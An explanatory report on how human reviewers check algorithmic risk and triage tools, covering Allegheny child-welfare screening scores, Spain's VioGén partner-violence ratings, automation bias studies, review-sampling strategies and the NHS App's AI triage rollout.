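| "Mandatory" | All such cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" | Below the mandatory threshold | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |

If the workers had always followed the displayed score, the two rates in each pair would be the same. When the score was too low, they often noticed that the family was at higher risk. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They followed more than half of the wrong "mandatory" labels, and among cases with lower displayed scores, they acted much the same whether or not the score was an overestimate.

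The outcomes of the visits support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Among calls that should have carried the "mandatory" label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the low scores had no effect. But the similar rates are hard to explain. Staff had investigated only 58% of such calls before the tool existed and 71% afterwards, and the label can't have caused the rise among calls that didn't show it. Perhaps the tool made workers consult the records more carefully in general, or perhaps there were too few badly underestimated cases to show a difference.

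The workers had several advantages. They had heard the call, they could look up the correct records in the county's own system, and they had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

This kind of fault was also easy to catch, because it made the score disagree with facts the workers could see. The recomputed scores come from the same two models, so the study can't show whether staff would notice a systematic bias in the models. For instance, even the recomputed score might overstate a family's risk if the family comes to the county's attention more often because it relies on public services.

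The study found little change in racial disparity. After the launch, the share of calls investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls that should have been "mandatory", the share rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. Neighbourhood poverty made no visible difference to how often staff investigated these calls.

### How VioGén rates a woman's risk

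Spanish police have used VioGén, a national system, since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe its two forms as classical statistical tools that work from a fixed list of risk factors, although newspapers often call the system AI. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* calls it an actuarial model, the kind of formula insurers use.

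*Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), from the Ministerio del Interior, sets out the current procedure. The officer handling the case, never the woman herself, fills in the first form. The officer tries to check her account against those of witnesses, relatives and the man, then answers yes, no or "not known" to each indicator. The computer then assigns one of four levels. A second form updates the level at fixed intervals if nothing new has happened. The number of active cases in the table comes from El Periódico de Ceuta's *La protección policial por violencia de género supera los 103.000 casos activos*.

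| Level | Active cases, end of January 2026 | Next review due within |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 25 | 72 hours |
| High | 953 | 7 days |
| Medium | 14,566 | 30 days |
| Low | 87,937 | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |

Each level has its own compulsory protection measures, so the boundaries between levels act as cut-offs. Police time limits how many women can be at the high level, though no rule does. The Madrid regional government says the region has about one protection officer for every 100 women.

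Once the computer has shown its result, the officer can raise the risk level only if there are signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, and can't lower it at all. Like the either-reader rule in breast screening, this can correct a rating that is too low but not one that is too high.

Officers seem to use this power rarely. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports a 2014 study which found that they accepted VioGén's rating 95% of the time. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the same figure, citing an audit by the Eticas Foundation. The figure is old, and officers should accept ratings that are correct, but such a high acceptance rate limits how many errors they can have corrected. If VioGén underrated ten women in every hundred, officers who changed five of the hundred ratings would have left at least five of those errors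 in place.

Sanz Gallardo blames workload and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A more basic problem is that the officer and the formula rely on the same interview. If a woman says little because she is afraid, or because she needs the man's income, both will underrate her danger. Even an officer with unlimited time might make this mistake.

Other officials can also rely on the rating, because the police send it to the court with the case file. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had estimated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls. The judge could have disagreed with the police about the risk but relied on their rating.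 Forensic doctors have also been able to carry out assessments since 2020, and they come closer to being a second ranker if they examine the woman and form their own view.

### Deaths among women with low ratings

At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint from *The New York Times*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* adds that in a review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women had ratings of negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo presents this as 55 of the 247, which would be a much smaller share.)

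VioGén does distinguish between women by risk, but the low-rated group is so large that it still accounted for 56% of the reviewed deaths. In 2024, 83% of the women in the system were at the two lowest levels. If that share was similar over the years of the review, the other 17% accounted for 44% of the deaths, which makes their risk of being killed about four times that of low-rated women. They also had more police protection, which presumably prevented some deaths.

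Counts from a single region are less informative. Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026) reports that men killed eight women in the Madrid region in 2025. Four of the women were in VioGén, all with low ratings, and in October 2026 the regional government demanded an urgent review, saying the algorithms "don't work". But if 85% of Madrid's cases are rated low, as they are nationally, ratings unrelated to the danger would still be low for all four women 52% of the time, so four deaths are too few to show whether the ratings help. The other four women weren't in the system, so no change to a rating could have protected them.

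A higher rating does not guarantee safety either. El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old woman in Córdoba whom VioGén rated at medium risk. A judge ordered her former husband to stay 500 metres away, and she declined a police escort. He killed her two days after she reported him, about an hour before their court hearing.

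### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2, in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness. The new instruction took effect on 30 June and abolished the lowest of the five old levels, under which some women were told that the police saw no appreciable risk. This may well improve their protection, but it doesn't move them ahead of anyone else in the ranking. Low-rated women still make up 85% of active cases.

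According to El Español, the new version also connects 11 court and prison databases and warns officers about men with records of violence against other women. These links matter more for the shared-information problem, because a conviction appears in a database whether or not the woman mentions it. When answers on the form indicate that a case could be lethal, the computer adds a notice advising the court to order further assessments. Those assessments could provide a second opinion, but only for women whose answers on the first form triggered the notice.

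The indicators are due to change next. In January 2026, after a man in Málaga province killed a 33-year-old woman whose risk had been rated low, the head of VioGén, Belén Crego, promised a thorough revision during the year in an interview published in La Voz de Galicia (*Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén*, 2026). On 1 December the interior minister announced a new predictive model. Its indicators will include attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, control of money, digital harassment and cruelty to pets, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The ministry said it was still developing the model. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the next government will have to introduce the new protocol, which follows a study of dozens of killings and attempted killings.

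### Automation bias

People show automation bias when they follow a tool's advice despite having enough information to know it is wrong. They may act on a false alarm, or fail to act because the tool raised no alarm. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool they have seen make mistakes, even when it is right.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had written it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

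| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose the least experienced group would have been right about 80% of the time without any suggestion. Their accuracy would fall to 20% if they copied wrong suggestions three times out of four and otherwise used their own judgement. The most experienced would have to copy a little under half the time to match their own result. These estimates of copying are probably too high, because correct suggestions must have helped the radiologists in the comparison, and their unaided accuracy may have been below 80%. The experiment was also artificial, because users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

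In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors each read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the least experienced doctors' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it. The moderately experienced doctors' ratings fell from 18 to 14, and the very experienced doctors' stayed at 19. The groups were small, but together with Dratsch's results, these findings suggest that experience helps, by an amount that varies with the task.

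Warnings may not stop people from following a system's wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, cites work in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable.

The Allegheny workers did better than most of these radiologists. They had information separate from the score, whereas the radiologists had only the image. The task also differed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do.

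### Judging before or after the score

An obvious remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Suppose a model has underrated 100 people, and a reviewer working alone would recognise 80 of them. If the reviewer sees the score first and copies it three times out of four, they catch only 20. The service would see the reviewer agree with the model in the other 80 cases and might take that as confirmation that the model was right.

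Recording the reviewer's judgement first also shows whether they later give way. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, their reasons were fairly evenly mixed: the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so their extra confidence added little independent evidence that the rating was right.

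Researchers also need the prior judgement to measure automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some of those trainees might have made the same mistake unaided, and only their answers from before they saw the suggestion would show how many.

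Recording a judgement before seeing the score takes time, and it means the service can't use the score to decide which files to skip. It also prevents reviewers from using what they know about the model's weaknesses, as doctors at the liver transplant centres could. A service can get both an independent judgement and the benefit of that knowledge if the reviewer records a view, sees the score, and then makes a final decision, giving a reason for any change. If that decision still differs from the score, another person can settle it, as in breast screening.

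In VioGén, choosing one of four levels before seeing the computer's result would take the officer only a few seconds, because the officer has already asked all the questions by that point. This would reduce anchoring, but it would not reduce the effect of what the woman left out.

### Where to spend 500 reviews

In Allegheny and Spain, a member of staff handles every case, but a service with more files than its staff can read has to choose among them. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 cases for 1,000 places, and staff have time to review 500. They might read the files ranked 1,001 to 1,500, since a small random error could have kept any of those people out. But they would never read the file of someone the model wrongly ranked 4,000th, even if they repeated the exercise many times.

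If they instead draw 500 files at random from the 9,000 below the cut-off, each file has a 5.6% chance (500/9,000) of being read, so the file of the person at 4,000 will probably go unread. But if the same flaw put 300 of the 9,000 there, the sample should contain about 17 of them, give or take 4. Seventeen similar mistakes are enough to reveal a pattern, and correcting the model then helps the other 283 people too.

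The reviewers still have to recognise the mistakes. If they catch 80%, they will find about 13 of the 17. If they see the score first and copy it three times out of four, they will find about 3, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck. They will also raise about 24 false alarms if they wrongly think that 5% of the other 483 cases deserved a place. The 13 real errors would still stand out if the people affected had something recognisable in common, such as the same illness, because only about one of the 24 false alarms should share it by chance.

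Splitting the reviews may be the best use of the time. Reviewing the 300 people just below the cut-off would help those who narrowly missed a place. Reviewing 200 of the remaining 8,700 at random would still find about 7 of the 300 people wrongly left out, if none of those 300 ranked close to the cut-off. Some reviews should also go to the top 1,000, because reviewers who read only files below the cut-off won't find anyone who holds a place by mistake.

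Random review works poorly for small groups. If the flaw affected 30 people instead of 300, a random sample of 500 would include fewer than two of them on average, and none 18% of the time. A service that already suspects that the model ranks people with a rare illness wrongly should read all 30 files. Otherwise, appeals from the people affected may be a better way to find the flaw.

Killings by partners or ex-partners are also too rare to show which ratings were wrong. Spain had 49 in 2025, and about 30% of the women killed were in VioGén. If a little over half of those women had low ratings, as in the earlier review, about one low-rated woman in 10,000 was killed that year. A random sample of 500 low-rated cases would almost certainly include none of these killings. Reviewers would have to judge the danger from each case file, without seeing the rating and preferably with information that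 the form didn't collect.

### When discretion makes the ranking worse

Critics of letting people change a model's ranking argue that people rank less reliably than models. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge decades of research in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts did. People who can see a model's prediction often still do worse than the model alone. When they do, an override is more likely to add an error than to remove one.

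In the review example, the reviewers catch 13 real errors but raise 24 false alarms. If each reviewer could award places alone, most of those places would go to the wrong people. A second reviewer with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm about 11 of the 13 real errors and only about 1 of the 24 false alarms. So it is reasonable to let one reviewer raise a doubt but to require two before anybody loses a place.

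Overrides can also be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges received risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where clerical mistakes made some sentencing recommendations too harsh or too lenient, judges tended to discount the harsh ones and were more inclined to follow the lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny workers did the reverse, correcting low scores better than high ones, so nobody can assume that human reviewers will catch errors in both directions.

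Inconsistency is another drawback of letting officers change ratings. When the Spanish government issued its 2025 instruction, 31,352 police users had worked with VioGén. If each applies a personal standard for raising a rating, two women with the same history can get different protection because they went to different police stations. Retraining so many officers would also take longer than changing one formula.

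These objections apply strongly to unlimited discretion, but less to a reviewer who has relevant information the model lacks. The Allegheny workers had such information, and their overrides did not visibly widen racial disparities. The Spanish rule sensibly bars officers from lowering a woman's rating, even if they don't believe her. Its weakness is that officers may leave a low rating unchanged even when they do.

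Consistent human judgement can be fed back into the model. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* tests a version of this on child-abuse hotline decisions, using agreement among experts as an extra guide to what the model should learn. Experts can agree because they share a prejudice, so somebody would have to check their judgement against later outcomes. The reasons officers give for overrides are useful even without a new training method. If officers in many towns had raised ratings because of attempted strangulation, and the ministry had counted their reasons, it could have considered adding that indicator to the form without waiting for a study of killings.

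## The triage tool in England's NHS App

Spanish police had used VioGén for years before researchers measured how rarely officers changed its ratings. England's health service is still introducing its national triage tool, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. The service can therefore decide now how clinicians will check the tool's results.

NHS England announced the rollout of the NHS App's AI triage tool in July 2026, in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. A patient describes a problem in the app and answers questions that an AI system adapts to the earlier answers. The tool then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to decide whom to see first. The service may be an appointment with a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community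 service or advice on self-care. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and every user of the app by April 2028. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the first 200,000 are in London. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that the government calls the tool "My NHS GP".

The tool uses cut-offs to direct people to services, and it influences the order of the queue by helping clinicians prioritise patients. A flaw could therefore send patients to the wrong service or put them too far down the queue.

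### Supplier and clinical review

NHS England's announcement doesn't name the supplier or the model, but several details suggest the tool is Visiba Triage. The trial took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients across four sites, whose senior partner, Ragu Rajan, praises the tool in the announcement. A Dr R. Rajan was one of the four doctors who evaluated Visiba Triage in Painter, Leung and colleagues' *AI enabled triage at the front door of primary care*, which Visiba publishes on its website. University of Oxford researchers are studying Visiba Triage, accessed through the NHS App, in Surrey and Sussex. The company's entry on a government purchasing site, Digital Marketplace's *VISIBA UK LIMITED*, describes a Class IIa medical device (one of the middle risk classes) trained on thousands of real cases.

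Visiba may not supply the whole country, even if it supplied the pilot. Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, told Pulse that the pilot involved "a couple of GP practices" that were already buying AI triage. A rival product, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, serves more than 200 practices and groups of practices, with about three million patients in total. The company planned to connect all of them to the NHS App in early 2026, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. Patients using the NHS App may therefore already be getting answers from different models.

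According to HTN, the tool wrote a summary in the pilot, a clinician reviewed it, and the practice phoned or texted the patient with the next steps. *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients*, an article on the small news site UKNIP, reports that clinicians will review all the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. An NHS blog post says that AI-assisted triage in the app will include clinical review. But the July announcement doesn't commit NHS England to reviewing every case after the national rollout.

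Painter and colleagues found that a clinician needed just under three minutes on average to review each request. A practice that received 200 requests a day would need almost ten hours of clinician time, so practices will be tempted to review fewer. They would save the most time by no longer checking patients whom the tool sends to a pharmacy or advises to look after themselves, but an underestimate of urgency matters most for those patients.

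### Patients who telephone

Patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways. James Murray, the health secretary, argues in LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app* that people who use the app will free up staff for those who prefer to call. Many may prefer to call, since just under half of respondents (49%) in a Health Foundation survey reported by Pulse were willing to use the new feature.

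Patients could avoid a flaw in the tool by telephoning the practice, much as the livers that centres allocate gave some patients a route outside the national order. A patient whom the app sends to a pharmacy could ring and ask a person instead. This works only if the patient doubts the advice and the person on the phone judges the case independently. In Painter and colleagues' evaluation, receptionists sometimes answered the tool's questions on behalf of callers, so the same tool ranked those callers too. Callers and app users also compete for the same appointments, so a practice has to decide how to rank people with a score against people without one.

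### How closely the tool agreed with GPs

Critics have identified the preprint *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* as the account of the Sussex pilot. The preprint covers 649 patients who asked for a same-day appointment between January and June 2024, two years before the announcement. Visiba Triage assigned each request one of eight urgency levels, using a modified version of the Manchester Triage System, a standard scale. The researchers compared these levels with GPs' ratings.

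The tool and the GPs chose the same level for 83.7% of patients. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.69. In its standard form,

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so the chance agreement here must have been about 47%. With eight equally common levels it would have been 12.5%. Most patients must therefore have fallen into a few levels, which makes 83.7% less impressive than it sounds, although 0.69 is still substantial agreement.

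The tool and the GPs disagreed about roughly 106 patients. The tool more often rated a patient too urgent than not urgent enough, and GPs never reclassified a patient it had called non-urgent as an emergency. But 649 patients are too few to rule out that error. Even if the tool had called all of them non-urgent, finding no missed emergencies would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 missed emergency in 200 patients.

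The preprint describes the tool's tendency to overrate urgency as safety-conscious, which is accurate for a single patient considered alone. But a practice has a fixed number of same-day appointments, so each patient whose urgency the tool overrates may take one from someone else.

The study also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so if the tool and the GP both rate a patient as non-urgent and the patient is in hospital the next day, it counts that as agreement. The tool and the GP may share such errors because both depend on what the patient chooses to mention. The GPs' ratings are also less independent if they saw the tool's answer first. The eight GPs the researchers interviewed were most confident in the tool for emergencies and self-care, and said it was poorly integrated with patients' medical records.

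Painter and colleagues' smaller evaluation shows how much difference the tool could make. They applied Visiba Triage to 336 patients who would previously have had a same-day appointment.

| Urgency according to the tool | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Within an hour | 10.1% |
| The same day | 16.6% |
| From the next day to a month | 60.4% |
| Self-care may be enough | 12.8% |

The tool rated 73% of these patients as able to wait at least until the next day or manage without an appointment. Clinicians disagreed with a non-urgent rating in 14 cases. In six of them, the tool had allowed 24 hours and the doctors wanted the patient seen within four. At that rate, about 1,800 of every 100,000 such patients would wait too long unless somebody corrected the rating. Because the estimate is based on only six cases, the true figure could be from about 700 to 3,900.

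### The disputed fall in telephone queues

NHS England says that the Sussex trial reduced the number of people queuing on the phone by 29% and maintained patient satisfaction. The preprint has no data on telephone queues. *The Miracle Statistic Revisited* (2026), from Trust the Evidence, a newsletter critical of the claim, reports that a *Sunday Express* journalist asked NHS England for the source of the 29% figure. After several weeks, NHS England replied that it came from an internal evaluation of GP telephone data, which compared five months before the practice introduced AI triage with five months after.

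The critics want to know how NHS England defined queuing, what happened to total calls, staffing and appointments, and whether it had written down its method in advance. They asked NHS England the last question on 29 July, had received no answer when they published, and referred the matter to the Office for Statistics Regulation. Pulse adds that NHS England hasn't published how many patients used the tool, whether demand simply moved from the telephone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell.

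The 29% may well be right, since a practice that gives patients another way to get in touch should expect a shorter telephone queue. But consecutive five-month periods cover different seasons, and if the periods were a year apart, staffing or the phone system could have changed. Following similar practices without the tool over the same months would have helped to separate its effect from these other causes.

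Some politicians and journalists have also turned the figure into a bigger claim. Murray told LBC that the volume of calls in the morning rush had fallen by about a third, and LBC's headline has him predicting a fall of a third in demand for GPs. A queue can shrink by 29% with a far smaller drop in calls. If one receptionist answers calls that arrive at random, and is busy for a share u of the time, the average number of callers waiting is

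u² / (1 − u).

A receptionist who is busy 90% of the time has 8.1 callers waiting on average. If calls fall by 3.5%, the average drops by 29%, to 5.7. Real practices have several receptionists and a rush at 8 a.m., so the numbers will differ, but small changes in calls or staffing can have large effects on a busy line. The length of the queue does not show whether the tool sends patients to the right place.

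### The evaluation by Oxford and RAND Europe

Researchers at a centre that the University of Oxford runs with RAND Europe, a policy research institute, are carrying out an independent evaluation, which they expect to finish by the end of January 2027. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) set out the plan in May. The researchers will review the literature and the market, interview patients and staff, accompany practice staff at work, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like. One of their questions is how to build such tools into the NHS App safely and fairly.

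The design suits a system that is still changing, but it won't produce an error rate. The protocol explicitly excludes metrics and evaluation frameworks. RAND Europe's project page, *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, now includes a question about what kind of monitoring would help the NHS decide whether to continue, but it doesn't list any findings yet.

The protocol summarises the existing evidence. Digital symptom checkers have been accurate about 48% to 90% of the time. There are few studies of AI triage at a patient's first contact with the health service, and they often discuss expected rather than measured benefits. Humans make the final decisions in current systems. Policymakers and developers are discussing fully automated triage, but it is unclear who would be liable for its mistakes.

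The other Oxford study may provide more reliable numbers. It combines Visiba Triage with software from Johns Hopkins University that summarises how complex a patient's medical history is, and tests whether this shortens waits for urgent care and is worth the money. Including medical history addresses the GPs' complaint about missing records. It could also introduce a new bias if people who have seldom seen a doctor appear to have simpler medical histories than they do, as happened when a model used cost as a proxy for illness. The study runs until August 2027, after the tool should have reached its first 200,000 patients but before the national deadline.

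### ChatGPT Health and written scenarios

Researchers have tested another AI triage tool, ChatGPT Health, more openly. This OpenAI service uses a large language model to give health advice directly to the public. Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties, and three doctors independently decided how urgent each one was. The team then presented each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether somebody played down the symptoms, which gave 960 answers.

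The tool under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors did. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on textbook emergencies, such as strokes, and on the two middle levels of urgency. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

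*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes what the 51.6% means. In the original test, the tool had to choose one of four letters and give a numerical confidence score, and it could not ask questions. Language models can behave differently when they pick a letter than when they write freely. The asthma case fits this objection, since the tool's explanation was better than its choice. But a triage tool has to end with some kind of choice, so the objection is stronger against the ban on questions, because asking questions is central to how the NHS tool works.

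The result can't be applied to the NHS App's tool, because that tool is a different product and a clinician reviews its advice in the pilot. In written scenarios, a doctor has already chosen the relevant facts, whereas a frightened patient may omit the most important one. Scenarios also don't show whether people follow the advice, or what happens to them if they do. The mix of cases is artificial, so 51.6% isn't the share of real emergencies that the tested tool would miss. The 960 answers also come from only 60 underlying cases. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls performance in real-world triage the litmus test, and thinks human clinicians currently do better at it.

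### How far an error could spread

NHS England could still choose one model for the whole country or let practices use several. Using several would allow comparisons between practices, as in the EDITH breast screening trial. But if the suppliers had all trained their models to match GPs' ratings, the models could all underrate the same symptom, and comparing practices would not reveal the error.

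The rollout is gradual. In March 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament that NHS England was piloting AI triage in one area and planned to add three more by the end of the 2026/27 financial year, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). Starting small limits the damage from a fault present at the start, but doesn't protect against one introduced by a later update unless updates also go to a few practices first. The July announcement doesn't mention how updates will work. Painter and colleagues describe a feedback loop through which Visiba Triage continually learns from clinicians, but Shaw and colleagues write that no continuously learning AI devices are in use in British healthcare. Both could be true if the company collects the feedback and releases a new version from time to time.

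Suppose a practice handles 4,000 requests a month, and an update raises the share of patients the tool advises to care for themselves from 12.8% to 15%. That is 88 more patients, about four times the usual chance variation, so a single practice could notice the change within a month. If the update instead misjudged a rare condition in one request per thousand, the monthly total would shift by only four, which is well within chance variation.

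Clinicians would have to find the rarer fault by reading a random sample of cases. They would need to check about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one error that affects one request in a thousand. At three minutes each, this would take 150 hours, which is a lot for one practice but little for a national service. If every practice used the same model, one sample of 3,000 would be enough for all of them, while five models would need five samples.

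The government has promised monitoring but hasn't said what it will consist of. In an October 2025 answer, Ahmed called continuous monitoring after deployment essential (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). Three months later he said the government had not estimated the resources this would need (Parallel Parliament).

Measuring error rates for separate groups would require even larger samples. Most of the 649 patients in the preprint were white women. If a tenth had belonged to ethnic minorities, and the tool had disagreed with GPs about 16% of them, as it did overall, the estimate for that group would have been uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Error rates may be harder to measure for older patients. Patients aged 60 or over had about a quarter of the odds of reporting higher satisfaction with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.52). If many of them telephone instead,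 the app will collect less evidence about the patients most likely to be seriously ill.
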